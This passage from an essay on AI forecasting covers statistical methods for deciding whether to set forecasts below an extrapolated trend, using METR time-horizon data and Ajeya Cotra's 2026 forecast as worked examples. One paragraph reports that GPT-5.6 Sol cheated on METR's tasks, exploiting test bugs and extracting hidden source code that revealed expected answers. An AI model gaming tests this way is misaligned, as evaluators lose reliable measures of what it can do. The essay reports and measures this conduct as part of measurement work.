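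She could avoid much of this argument by looking up how often similar trends have broken before. The best-known counts cover sudden jumps in progress, so they help estimate q but not p. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* examined 37 technological trends and found ten events that clearly added more than a century's worth of progress at the previous rate. Five more added between ten and a hundred years' worth. Another 48 events departed from the past trend by at least ten years, but the earlier trend was too unclear for the researchers to be confident. *Discontinuous progress investigation* warns that the trends were picked because they seemed likely to contain large jumps, so the count is a loose upper bound on how common such jumps are.

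A post on the forum LessWrong, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, tried to sample 50 technologies more fairly. Between four and twelve had a big discontinuity, and the rate was roughly 1 percent a year among technologies that ever showed one. If every discontinuity were large enough to lift the outcome above the median, q would be about 3 percent over three years. With p at 20 percent, the forecaster's median would rise from 64 to 66.

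Gradual acceleration is a separate matter, and people often set its probability by argument. In a reply on *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, one AI forecaster explains that his team originally gave equal weight to exponential and faster-than-exponential growth in the time horizon, mainly for conceptual reasons. He largely agreed with Hilton about how little the past data could show. A q near 50 percent would outweigh a 20 percent chance of a slowdown and put the median well above the trend, if the acceleration came soon enough to matter. The argument that tasks get harder often rests on the same kind of evidence, so there seems to be little reason for a forecaster to include one and leave out the other.

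### Two ways to fool yourself

Past data may already include the slowdowns she wants to allow for. Suppose one in five past three-year stretches was slow, with one doubling instead of three, and this pattern will continue. The correct median is then 65. But a trend fitted over a long window averages the slow stretches with the rest, which gives 2.6 doublings per three years and an extrapolation of 61 before she makes any allowance. The slow stretches also raise her estimate of the spread from one doubling to about 1.3. If she then applies the formula with p at 20 percent, she gets 46, because she has counted the same slowdowns in the slope, the spread and p.

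How much of this happens in practice depends on how forecasters estimate spread from past series. A forecaster can check for the problem by looking for slow spells in the fitting window. If they occur about as often as she expects them in future, she should leave p out. If there are none, she can add p, but a long window without slow spells is also a reason to keep p small.

The other danger is that the forecaster chooses the median first and then works out what chance of a slowdown would produce it. A 10 percent chance gives 73, 20 percent gives 64, and 30 percent gives 54. All three chances sound reasonable, so she could justify whichever median she already preferred, and the formula would only make her choice look rigorous.

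It helps if the forecaster defines what would count as a slowdown and writes p down before calculating the median. It also helps to check what p implies over longer periods. A constant risk that gives 20 percent over three years gives 52 percent over ten, so she can't also publish a ten-year forecast just below the trend. At the same risk, Moore's law would have had about a 2 percent chance of lasting fifty years. That comparison is a little unfair, since people talk about Moore's law because it lasted. But if she would have put p at 20 percent for nearly every trend she has looked at, she should count how many of them broke.

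### The median, the mean and the tails

The severity of a possible slowdown affects the mean much more than the median. Loh explains that in contaminated data, a small share of extreme values can move the mean any distance but can shift the median only by a limited amount. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that growth stops now and a 20 percent chance that its speed doubles, which would take the invented series to 640. The median stays at 80, but the mean rises from 102 to about 226.

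Two forecasts can also have the same median but different distributions. The last two columns below both have a median of 64. The forecaster gets one by moving the whole curve down, and the other by keeping the trend as her main case and adding a 20 percent chance that growth stops now.

| | On the trend | Whole curve moved down | 20% chance of a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 80 | 64 | 64 |
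| Mean | 102 | 81 | 84 |
| Chance of less than 30 | 8% | 14% | 25% |
| Chance of more than 160 | 16% | 9% | 13% |

The median is the right number for a single forecast that will be scored by how many doublings it misses by. An investor who holds shares in many independent projects of this kind, and earns in proportion to what each one reaches, needs the mean. A planner who has to expand a power grid before demand passes 160 needs the upper tail. If the reason for lowering the median is that growth might stop, moving the whole curve down would make the planner underestimate the risk of demand passing 160.

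The lower tail matters to a lender whose borrower can't repay if the series ends below 30. The lender learns very little from seeing the median moved from 80 to 64, because the chance of default could be 14 or 25 percent depending on what the forecaster meant by the move. If growth stopped, the borrower would almost certainly default, so the lender should ask the forecaster for p.

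## How a forecasting record can test the allowance

A single result can't show whether the forecaster who chose 64 should have made the allowance. Even if 64 was exactly right as a median, the invented series had a 37 percent chance of ending above 80, so she would learn little if it ended at 90. She might find out from a long run of forecasts, as long as she wrote down the trend's value each time as well as her own.

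### Keeping two numbers for each question

She has to define the trend before she knows the outcome, by choosing the data, the fitting window and the starting value, and stating a rule that turns them into a forecast, such as "continue the average growth of the last five years from the latest value". She should also say who will measure the outcome and on what date. In the invented series, the rule gives 80. She records that, then her own median of 64 and her reason for going below the trend.

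When the outcome arrives, she calculates each forecast's absolute error, which is its distance from the outcome in doublings. If the series ends at 50, the trend missed by 0.68 doublings and her median by 0.36. If it ends at 100, the trend missed by 0.32 and her median by 0.64. Either way the errors differ by 0.32, the full allowance, and they would differ by the same amount if the series ended at 5 or at 5,000. The difference is smaller only if the outcome falls between 64 and 80, and the forecasts tie at about 72. Each question is therefore close to a fixed win or loss of 0.32 doublings for her median. She averages the differences over all her questions to see which forecast came closer.

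Absolute error suits this comparison because it is a special case of pinball loss, the standard score for a quantile. A quantile is a value with a stated share of the probability below it, so the median is the 50 percent quantile. For a share τ, a forecast q and an outcome y, the loss is

τ × (y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − τ) × (q − y) if y is below it.

For a 20th-percentile forecast, a miss of one doubling adds 0.2 to the loss if the outcome is above the forecast and 0.8 if it is below. For a median, it adds 0.5 either way, so the loss is half the absolute error, and both measures rank forecasts in the same order. If a forecaster raises her median slightly, her error shrinks if the outcome is above it and grows by the same amount if the outcome is below, so she gains on average only while the outcome is more likely to be above. She therefore gets her best expected score by stating the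 value she thinks the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below, and shading it for caution worsens that score.

Measuring errors in doublings assumes that a doubling means roughly the same thing everywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI capability has this property. If so, a miss between 5 and 10 hours of time horizon may not be comparable with a miss between 50 and 100, and averaging them is questionable. The objection matters less within a single question when the forecasts are close together. For example, forecasts of 64 and 80 are equally wrong at an outcome of 72 on an ordinary scale and 71.6 on a logarithmic one.

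The starting value can matter more than the scale. Cotra forecast that the leading AI companies would have $17 billion in combined annualized revenue at the end of 2025, up from a reported $4.5 billion a year earlier. Actual revenue was $30.5 billion, 0.84 doublings above her forecast. She recounts on Planned Obsolescence that she had multiplied the starting figure she was given, and that a friend who looked into it thought it was really about $6.4 billion. Applying the same multiple to $6.4 billion gives about $24 billion, which cuts the miss to a third of a doubling.

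### Half the outcomes should land above

A simpler check needs no record of the trend. If a forecaster's medians are calibrated, about half the outcomes will be above them, so she can count how many were. If 18 of 20 outcomes were higher than she forecast, she has been setting her medians too low.

She can pass this check and still forecast less accurately than the trend. Suppose half her questions concern fields where progress stays on trend and half concern fields where it falls one doubling short, but she confuses the two. She takes a full doubling off the fields that stay on trend and nothing off the fields that slow down. With a spread of one doubling, 84 percent of outcomes exceed her median in the first group and 16 percent in the second, so exactly half exceed it overall. The bare trend fails the check because only a third of outcomes exceed it, yet its average error is 0.98 doublings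 and hers is 1.17.

Her allowances were right on average, but she applied them to the wrong questions. That mistake can show up in a question-by-question comparison of errors, but not in a count of outcomes above and below her medians.

### How many questions it takes

In the previous section, a 20 percent chance of a serious slowdown justified lowering the median by about 0.3 spreads. If the trend holds, about 62 percent of outcomes will fall above the lowered median, instead of 50 percent. That is about 12 outcomes in 20 questions instead of 10, but a fair coin lands heads at least 12 times in 20 about a quarter of the time.

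Statisticians usually want a test that raises a false alarm no more than 5 percent of the time and catches a real error 80 percent of the time. By that standard, she needs about 140 independent questions to detect the difference between 62 and 50 percent. She needs only about 87 if she also uses the size of each miss, dividing each error by the spread for that question and testing whether the average result differs from zero. The smaller number depends on the errors being bell-shaped and the spreads being well estimated.

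A forecast whose median is off may still be better than the other forecast. The last column below gives the number of questions needed to show, from absolute errors, that one forecast was better than another if the better one was exactly right.

| Gap in spreads | Outcomes above the lower median if the higher is right | Questions to detect the error by counting | Questions using standardised errors | Questions to show which forecast was closer |
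|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 62% | 140 | 87 | 500 |
| 0.5 | 69% | 51 | 31 | 170 |
| 1 | 84% | 14 | 8 | 37 |

The numbers in the last column are so much larger because the forecasts tie when the true median lies halfway between them. The true median is only 0.15 spreads from that halfway point, and the forecaster has to establish which side it is on. Halving a distance roughly quadruples the number of questions needed to detect it.

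A company that adjusts thousands of sales forecasts a year could collect 500 independent cases, but someone who forecasts AI benchmarks could not. Not knowing which forecast is better does her less harm, though, because with a gap of 0.3 spreads, choosing the wrong one raises the average error by only about 4 percent. Habitually setting medians a whole spread too low raises the error far more, and a few dozen questions are enough to detect it.

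### Fifty questions that count as three

Those sample sizes assume independent questions, and forecasts made in the same year about the same field are rarely independent. If a new training method makes AI systems better at programming, scores will jump on every programming benchmark at once. Suppose any two of n questions have errors with a correlation of r. For estimating the average error, they are worth only

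n/(1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, fifty questions count as about three. Five hundred also count as about three, because the formula never rises above 1/r. Even a correlation of 0.05 reduces fifty questions to about 14.

Adding years helps much more than adding AI questions within a year. If errors in different years are independent, a forecaster who answers fifty such questions every year needs about 27 years to get the equivalent of 87 independent questions. She can also add questions from unrelated fields, though that tests whether allowances help in general rather than in AI specifically. Either way, she should average the differences within each year and field before testing them, so that one good year for AI doesn't count as fifty pieces of evidence.

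Cotra's record shows that a single year's results can mislead. She found that she had overestimated 2025 progress on nearly every benchmark she forecast. The exception was FrontierMath, where the best score jumped from about 2 percent to about 24 percent a week after she registered her forecast. Someone who learned only from that year would have lowered her medians for 2026. This would have made her FrontierMath forecast less accurate, because the 2026 results exceeded what she had forecast.

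The trend itself is hard to test when the data series is short. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures but not on WeirdML V2, a benchmark with only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Epoch AI warns that a year of data gives limited power to detect a break, so the lack of a visible break there doesn't prove that the old trend held.

### Which questions get into the record, and when

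Someone who lists well-known trends today will mostly pick ones that lasted, so forecasts that follow the trend without an allowance will look accurate. AI benchmarks have a different bias. Epoch AI notes that its three accelerating measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies have focused their training and a computer can check the answer. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. The best protection is to choose the questions before anyone knows the results and to score all of them, including those where the forecaster made a large allowance that turned out to be wrong.

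Scoring too early also distorts the record. If a forecaster predicts when each of ten milestones will arrive and scores herself halfway to the dates she gave, only the early arrivals will have happened, so every scored question will suggest that she was too pessimistic. The same problem arises when a question asks for the highest value reached by a deadline. Because the highest value so far can only rise, it can prove a forecast too low months before the deadline, but a forecast that is too high can't be proven wrong until the deadline arrives.

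Some measures reach their limit before the thing they measure stops growing. The forecasts can still be compared if that limit is above both of them. If the invented series is known only to have ended above 100, the forecast of 80 still beat the forecast of 64 by 0.32 doublings. But a result of "at least 60" doesn't show which forecast was closer. Discarding questions where the measure hit its limit biases the record towards the lower forecast, because the discarded outcomes are disproportionately high. Measurement delays have a similar effect. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the organisation may measure a system some time after its release or not at all, so the highest reported value can lag behind the best system.

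### A median of 24 hours

Cotra's January 2026 forecast had most of these problems. She forecast the longest time horizon, at 50 percent success, that METR would have reported by the end of December. Her median was 24 hours, her 20th percentile was 15 and her 80th was around 40, although she thought METR might not be able to precisely measure a value that high. Those percentiles correspond to a spread of about 0.84 doublings, so an allowance of 0.3 spreads would be a quarter of a doubling, which would lower 24 hours to about 20.

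The choice of fitting window made more than five times as much difference as the allowance. The 2019 to 2025 rate implied 16 hours and the rate since 2024 implied 43, a gap of 1.4 doublings. In January there was only limited reason to favour the later window. METR's first report had noted a possible speed-up in 2024, but according to *METR Time Horizons* it based this on only six data points.

Cotra hadn't worked out either figure when she made the forecast. She later explained on Planned Obsolescence that she used a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, which gave 20 hours, and moved up to 24 in case the faster pace was real. She also dated her five-hour starting point to the beginning of January, although Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November. The five weeks she left out amount to 0.18 of a doubling at the slower rate and 0.32 at the faster one, as much as the whole allowance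 in the invented series.

Two weeks after Cotra made her forecast on 14 January, METR replaced its task suite with a larger one, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 (METR 2026). METR thought the new tasks likely had a slightly different mix of difficulty and so reflected a slightly different trend. Over a year, five hours grows to 51 at the old rate and to 86 at the new one. Both estimates cover the same period, so the change of tasks alone accounts for this difference of three-quarters of a doubling. A fair test of Cotra's forecast would use the figures available to her on 14 January, but someone who rebuilt "the trend since 2024" from METR's current data would get the 89-day doubling time without noticing the change.

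By early March she had judged her forecast much too low. METR had estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, at about 12 hours. That was only half her median, so her judgment depended on the growth she expected by the end of the year. It was reasonable, since even if the horizon doubled only every seven months, 12 hours in February would grow to about 32 by December. She now guessed that the true figure at the end of the year would be over 100 hours on similar tasks, if anyone could measure it.

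She later preferred to use the 2025 rate alone, which gives 54 hours. That may be sound, but she chose that window after seeing a result that favoured it. It needs to be tested on later questions before anyone concludes that it forecasts better than the long trend.

### What METR could measure

The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 hours to 66, a range of 3.6 doublings. METR first estimated 14.5 hours. Correcting an error in its statistical model lowered the estimate to 12 hours, a drop of more than a quarter of a doubling.

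According to Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, METR can estimate a system's horizon precisely only if its suite includes some tasks the system can't do. The suite had few such tasks for Opus 4.6. By Cotra's count, it had 19 tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once in about six attempts. Only five of the 19 had measured human times, and METR had estimated the rest. By contrast, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, had measured human times for 148 of its 169 tasks. Lee reports that METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy".

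METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that systems had nearly exhausted even the enlarged suite. The next leading system, Claude Mythos Preview, had an estimated time horizon of "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer.

GPT-5.6 Sol raised a different problem in June, because it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR (2026) counts exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids as cheating. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that the estimated horizon ranges from 11.3 hours to over 270, depending on how METR treats such attempts. The range spans more than four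 and a half doublings, and METR doesn't consider any of the values reliable.

In November METR published results from a new suite with much longer tasks. In the report's title, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say that capabilities relevant to AI research "are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure". Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent systems such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and rounded, and most of the human times in the new suite are again estimates.

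The new suite also includes work that a computer can't check. METR asked AI systems to design evaluations for its researchers, who judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The suite has too few of these tasks to fit a trend, so a forecaster who expects difficulty to slow progress on tasks that require judgement can't yet test that view against METR's data.

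Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, argues that the slowdown is already visible in real work. Using Google's and OpenAI's own figures, he estimates the length of task that AI systems complete 80 percent of the time for each company's staff. His estimates are about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upward for unclear or impossible requests. METR-style horizons inferred from a capability index are 41 and 33 times as long, a gap of more than five doublings. Part of the gap may arise because METR measures task length by how long a generally skilled programmer takes, and a specialist in the field might be up to ten times faster. If the ratio were constant, whatever its size, both horizons would grow at the same rate. Naam's stronger evidence is that OpenAI's real-task horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies. That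 is a few months of data from one company, but if the slower growth continues, an allowance that made a forecast of METR's measure less accurate could have improved a forecast of real work.

### Scoring the 24 hours

The answer to Cotra's question depends on which of these measurements is used. The table gives each forecast's error, in doublings, for four possible answers.

| Longest horizon at the end of 2026 | 2019–2025 rate (16 hours) | Cotra's median (24 hours) | Rate since 2024 (43 hours) | 2025 rate (54 hours) |
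|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours, the lower bound for Mythos Preview | 0.0 | 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 40 hours, about a work week | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 100 hours, near Cotra's revised guess | 2.6 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 270 hours, the high reading for GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 2.3 |

These forecasts can be ranked without a precise measurement. Cotra's median is more accurate than the long trend if the actual figure is above about 20 hours, and less accurate than the trend since 2024 if it is above about 32. METR's November results suggest a figure above both thresholds, though they come from different tasks. Cotra had expected METR to need new tasks to measure even 24 hours, and she accepted in advance that these would change the mix of tasks somewhat.

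It is much less clear whether her forecast supports making an allowance for difficulty. She set her median of 24 hours more than half a doubling above the long trend, and the November figures suggest that she was right to. But that median was 0.84 doublings below the trend since 2024, which looks like an allowance that made her forecast worse. By her own account, she made no allowance, so anyone who scores the forecast as one is choosing the trend after the fact.

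She could have prevented this in January by adding the line "118-day doubling time, from 4 hours 49 minutes on 24 November". Anyone could then have worked out a trend value of 51 hours for the end of December and compared it with her forecast of 24 hours. That would still have been only one question, and testing a small allowance takes several hundred.

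## Tests of damped and undamped trends on past data

Hindcasts can give statisticians hundreds of forecasting questions at once, and the allowance they have tested most in this way is the damped trend, with its shrinking slope. In the version that Gardner and McKenzie tested in 1985, the forecast h steps ahead is

level + (φ + φ² + … + φ^h) × slope.

The level is an estimate of where the series stands now, and the slope is an estimate of its change per step. Both give recent data the most weight. With φ at 1 the forecast is a straight line, and with φ at 0 it is flat. For values in between, the forecast gradually levels off, never rising above the level by more than φ/(1 − φ) times the slope.

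In the invented series, the level is 10 and the slope is one doubling a year. With φ at 0.9, growth over the next three years is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 2.44 doublings instead of three, so the forecast is about 54 instead of 80. Growth over ten years is just under six doublings, and total growth never exceeds nine. A forecast of 64 would require a φ of about 0.945. The forecaster also has to check the length of the step, because a φ of 0.9 per month would give a forecast of only 17 after three years.

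### A thousand business and economic series

In 1982 Spyros Makridakis and colleagues ran a competition in which 21 automatic methods forecast 1,001 series, mostly company sales, industry sales and economic statistics. Methods that extended a straight line typically overshot when forecasting far ahead, and damping began as a way to correct this. Gardner and McKenzie took the same series and withheld the last six observations from each yearly series, eight from each quarterly series and 18 from each monthly series. For each series, they chose the φ between 0 and 1 that gave the smallest squared one-step-ahead errors on the earlier data. The table gives the resulting forecast errors as percentages of the actual values.

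| Steps ahead | Mean error, damped | Mean error, straight line | Median error, damped | Median error, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3 | 8.7 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 13.0 | 14.1 | 7.2 | 6.9 |
| 6 | 17.9 | 19.7 | 9.3 | 9.1 |
| 12 | 16.7 | 19.9 | 9.3 | 10.2 |
| 18 | 21.7 | 24.8 | 11.9 | 13.0 |

For the typical series, damping made almost no difference up to six steps ahead. It lowered the mean error by preventing some very large misses. The gains were clearer at 12 and 18 steps, but only the monthly series were forecast that far, so those steps mean 12 and 18 months.

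Yearly series are closer to the technology forecasts in earlier sections, and damping made little difference to their accuracy. Gardner and McKenzie's smaller sample included 20 yearly series, most with a strong trend. The search chose a φ below 1 for only about a fifth of the 20, and average accuracy was about the same as with a straight line. In the quarterly and monthly series, where trends were more erratic, the search chose damping more than 70 percent of the time and accuracy improved.

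A commercial system in the same competition, Lewandowski's FORSYS, damped the trend in every series according to how noisy the series was. It did well on median error but made some extremely large errors, and its forecasts fell far below the data when a series had a strong trend. A forecaster who always lowers the median to allow for harder tasks also risks forecasting far too low when the trend is strong.

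These results are also hard to apply to exponential trends, because Gardner and McKenzie extended the values themselves, not their logarithms. The invented series rose from 5 to 10 in the past year, so a straight line with that slope reaches 25 in three years, and damping it with φ at 0.9 gives 22. Both are far below the 80 that continued doubling would give. Gardner and McKenzie thought a φ above 1, which makes the forecast exponential, was probably dangerous in an automatic system. That was sensible for stock control, but it means their test never compared a damped exponential with an undamped one.

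The damped trend continued to do well in later tests. A method called Theta beat it in the M3 competition of 2000, which had 3,003 series. Gardner (2015), in *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*, knew of no other study in which any method had done so, and Theta did much worse than the damped trend on telecommunications data. But Theta also reduces the trend, as other statisticians showed that it amounts to simple smoothing plus half the slope of a line through the data. The evidence that some reduction helps with series of this kind is therefore fairly strong, but it is weaker for any particular way of doing it.

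### A slope that can restart

Gardner and McKenzie first justified damping by arguing that a straight line must break down eventually. Twenty-five years later, in *Damped trend exponential smoothing* (2010), they proposed instead that the slope can change at any time. At each step the slope continues with probability φ, and otherwise a new one replaces it. Today's slope therefore survives to step i with probability φ^i. Since the new slopes average zero, the expected growth is the damped sum. A slope lasts φ/(1 − φ) steps on average, which is nine when φ is 0.9.

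On this account, a φ of 0.9 per year means a 10 percent chance each year that the trend breaks, or 27 percent over three years. This is the same chance of a slowdown, p, that the forecaster used to calculate how far to move the median. The model does not require the tasks to get harder, and the chance of a break is the same every year.

The damped forecast is also a mean, because McKenzie and Gardner chose it to minimise squared error. Suppose that growth in the invented series stops when the trend breaks, and that ordinary error has a spread of one doubling. The mean is then 2.44 doublings above today's value, which gives 54, but the median is about 61. Using the damped trend as a median forecast therefore puts the forecast further below the trend than this version of the model justifies.

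The assumption that new slopes average zero may suit sales figures, which can turn down as easily as up, but it is harder to accept for a technology that has improved for decades at varying speeds. If new slopes instead average half the old slope, the same φ gives an average of 2.72 doublings and a forecast of 66.

Gardner and McKenzie (2009) argue in *Why the damped trend works* that the method does well partly because fitting it amounts to choosing among about ten simpler methods. When they fitted it to the M3 series, the best parameters produced a true damped trend, with a slope that keeps updating, in only 43 percent of them. In about a quarter, they produced a fixed early slope that gradually died out, and in 10 percent, the ordinary undamped method. The rest were other special cases, including random walks.

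Some damping appeared in 84 percent of the series when the starting values for level and slope were estimated from the first five observations of the fitting period. When Gardner and McKenzie estimated them from the whole period instead, the share with damping fell to 70 percent and the share with a true damped trend fell to 28 percent. The average forecast error rose only from 13.5 to 13.8 percent. If such different amounts of damping forecast almost equally well, a fitted φ is weak evidence of how fast a trend is fading.

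Yearly data again needed less damping than monthly data. An undamped trend fitted best in 29 or 43 percent of the yearly series and 5 or 21 percent of the monthly ones, depending on the starting values.

### Who should choose the damping

In a 2015 review, Armstrong, Green and Graefe told forecasters to use judgement to decide when to damp a trend. Gardner replied with a paper in the same journal issue. He supported their general case for caution but objected to most of the details.

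Gardner agreed that forecasters should damp a trend when the series is unstable, but thought they would have trouble judging by eye whether it is unstable enough. The review also recommended heavy damping when the trend runs against the known causes acting on a series. Gardner pointed out that forecasters would have to notice a change in those causes as it happens, or predict one. Another rule was to damp the trend when the forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back. Gardner considered that too cautious because, when he forecast how many frequent-flyer miles airline customers would redeem, mergers and rule changes often left him with a short relevant history and strong reasons to expect growth.

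The last disagreement matters most for recent AI forecasts. The review's rule is to damp the short-term trend towards the long-term one when the two differ. Gardner knew of no evidence for this, and observed that every lasting change of direction begins as a short-term departure. In January 2026, the rule would have lowered an end-of-year forecast for METR's time horizon from 43 hours towards 16. Later measurements are rough, but they favour the higher number.

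Gardner favoured estimating φ from the data. A strong trend with little noise gives a φ near 1 and almost no damping, while an erratic trend gives heavy damping. In an inventory system he studied, the damped trend cut the money tied up in stock by 7 percent, or $30 million, compared with a method that ignored trends. Extending a straight line produced absurdly large stocks. In *Fitting the damped trend method of exponential smoothing*, Gardner and Acar (2019) found that careful fitting improves accuracy significantly, and that choosing parameters to minimise absolute instead of squared error usually works better.

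Gardner concedes that the damped-trend method may forecast too low when a series has a strong trend. It also needs enough data to estimate the damping parameter φ, and a new technology may have only a dozen data points. Still, his approach helps avoid counting difficulty twice, because the fitted φ will tend to reflect only the slowing that harder tasks have already caused.

### The costs of 53 technologies

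Farmer and Lafond ran a test that the business competitions left out, extending exponential trends without damping for the costs of technologies ranging from transistors to beer. For each technology, they averaged five successive yearly changes to get the trend, then forecast every later year in their data, up to 20 years ahead. They then moved the window forward a year at a time and repeated the process, which produced 6,391 hindcasts.

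They found no significant bias in either direction in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Over longer periods, progress was slightly slower than the trend predicted, though far fewer technologies had records long enough to check. If the typical technology had slowed as a φ of 0.9 per year implies, after 11 years it would have made only 56 percent of the predicted progress, measured in doublings. A shortfall that large would probably have shown up. A general allowance for difficulty would therefore have made forecasts for the first decade too pessimistic on average.

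But the sample favours the trend. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster halfway through those records couldn't have known which technologies to leave out, and a technology that improved early and then stalled was more likely to be dropped. The result applies best to technologies that a forecaster has other reasons to believe will keep improving.

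Farmer and Lafond also found that longer fitting windows gave smaller errors, up to 16 yearly changes, the most they could test on a reasonable number of technologies. Errors fell about as much as they would expect if each technology had one constant underlying rate. If slopes restarted every nine years or so, old data should have stopped helping sooner. This somewhat supports the review's advice to use long series, at least for costs.

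### What past errors say about the spread

The spread of those hindcast errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the random-walk formula predicts, but with independent yearly shocks the formula gave mean squared errors only about half as large as the real ones. Farmer and Lafond corrected this by letting 63 percent of each year's shock carry over into the next year's change. In the invented series, with twenty yearly changes to work from, this carryover raises the three-year spread from just under one doubling to about one and a quarter.

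They picked 63 percent because it matched the errors, but the carry-over they estimated from the individual series averaged only about 25 percent. Part of the difference may come from occasional breaks in the trends, which are in the hindcasts even though they did not model them separately.

If a forecaster bases the spread of her forecast on errors like these, the spread therefore already allows for slowdowns as frequent as those in the records. A spread estimated from a few calm years of one series leaves out such slowdowns and will be too narrow.

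Fast-improving technologies also had larger shocks. On Farmer and Lafond's fitted line, a technology that improves by one doubling a year has yearly shocks with a standard deviation of about 0.8 doublings, compared with the 0.5 assumed for the invented series. Few technologies improved that fast, and the size of their shocks varied a good deal. The standard deviation is about 0.35 doublings for transistors, 0.46 for hard drives and 1.2 for DNA sequencing.

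### Experience curves

A forecaster who expects progress to slow because of its inputs might prefer a model that includes an input. Under the experience curve, or Wright's law, cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles, so costs fall more slowly when production grows more slowly. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) tested this on 51 products and technologies in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, again using hindcasts from short windows.

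They gave the experience curve a large advantage by supplying each industry's actual future production, but it still forecast only about as well as a plain time trend. As in Jones's growth model, steady growth in inputs gives steady growth in output. If cumulative production grows at a constant rate r, and each one percent increase lowers cost by ω percent, then cost falls at the constant rate ωr and the two models give the same forecast. Production in most of these industries grew fairly smoothly and exponentially, so knowing future production added little to the forecasts.

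Adjusting forecasts for expected changes in production would therefore have improved them little on average, even if the forecaster had predicted those changes perfectly. The experience curve becomes useful when there is reason to expect production to depart from its past trend, such as a government plan to double the rate of building. Its usefulness then depends on production actually causing costs to fall, which the hindcasts don't establish. Lafond and colleagues mention research by Magee and others on fields where costs kept falling exponentially even though patent output, used as a stand-in for experience, did not grow exponentially.

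Not all studies reach the same result. An earlier study by Alberth, which Lafond and colleagues discuss, found that experience curves performed much better than time trends. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) compared three kinds of experience curve with a time trend in out-of-sample tests. It uses a curve based on worldwide deployment for its own forecasts, so that each country benefits from what the others build.

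### Ceilings that early data cannot reveal

People who expect progress to run out often fit an S-curve, which rises almost exponentially, passes an inflection point where growth is fastest in absolute terms, and then flattens towards a ceiling. The standard version is the logistic curve. If y is the current value, L the ceiling and k the unrestrained growth rate, its proportional growth rate is

k × (1 − y/L).

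While y is small compared with L, the bracket is almost exactly one, so the ceiling has almost no effect on the data. Suppose the invented series is now at 10 and would double every year without a ceiling. In three years it will reach 75 if the ceiling is 1,000, but only 59 if the ceiling is 200. It is hard to tell from current data which ceiling applies, because the two growth rates now differ by 0.04 of a doubling a year, less than a tenth of an ordinary yearly shock.

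Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, show that it can be impossible to predict where growth will level off, even from unlimited data without noise. They construct S-curves that are exactly exponential until they reach half their ceiling, so data from before that point can't distinguish a low ceiling from a high one. A forecaster who fits a logistic curve gets a definite estimate of the ceiling only because she has assumed how the curve will bend.

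Fitted logistic curves also tend to place the inflection point too early. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic and fitted logistic curves as the cases came in. The estimated inflection point stayed close to the date of each forecast until the real one had passed. Similarly, analysts have repeatedly predicted an imminent peak in world oil production for decades, while production kept rising. In July 2020 a peer-reviewed paper predicted that Covid-19 would infect 14 million people in total. By September 2021 the count was at least ten times that.

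*Forecasting* (2020), a broad survey of the field, warns that fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as their settings allow, and it advises choosing the fit with the highest ceiling. Forecasters disagree about how early they can estimate a ceiling. Some trust no estimate made before the curve's midpoint, while Debecker and Modis have published tables of the uncertainty in these estimates for different amounts of data and noise. In either case, a logistic curve that bends just after the last data point is weak evidence for a lower median, because such fits often do this when the series has not begun to bend.

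### A logistic curve for time horizons

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizon estimates for 15 leading systems, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max of November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, five months before the data ended. The researchers concluded that a plateau was at least plausible, but said they meant to show how fragile the exponential forecast was, not to replace it.

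The curve fitted past data well, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340 for METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. They fitted their curve to the raw horizons, so the few longest ones had the most influence on the fit, whereas METR fitted its exponential to their logarithms. Ge and colleagues also had too little data to hold any back for a test.

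Later systems provide that test. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR's estimates at the time ran from about 1.5 hours for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 to 2.25 hours for GPT-5 in August, so this curve had to level off between 3 and 4.5 hours. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, released five days after the last system in the data, was already above that range, though its wide interval left room for doubt. Claude Opus 4.6 followed at about 12 hours in the month the paper appeared, and Claude Mythos Preview later reached at least 16. METR's switch to a larger set of tasks raised its estimate for GPT-5 by a little over half, but that change is too small to reconcile the curve with the later estimates.

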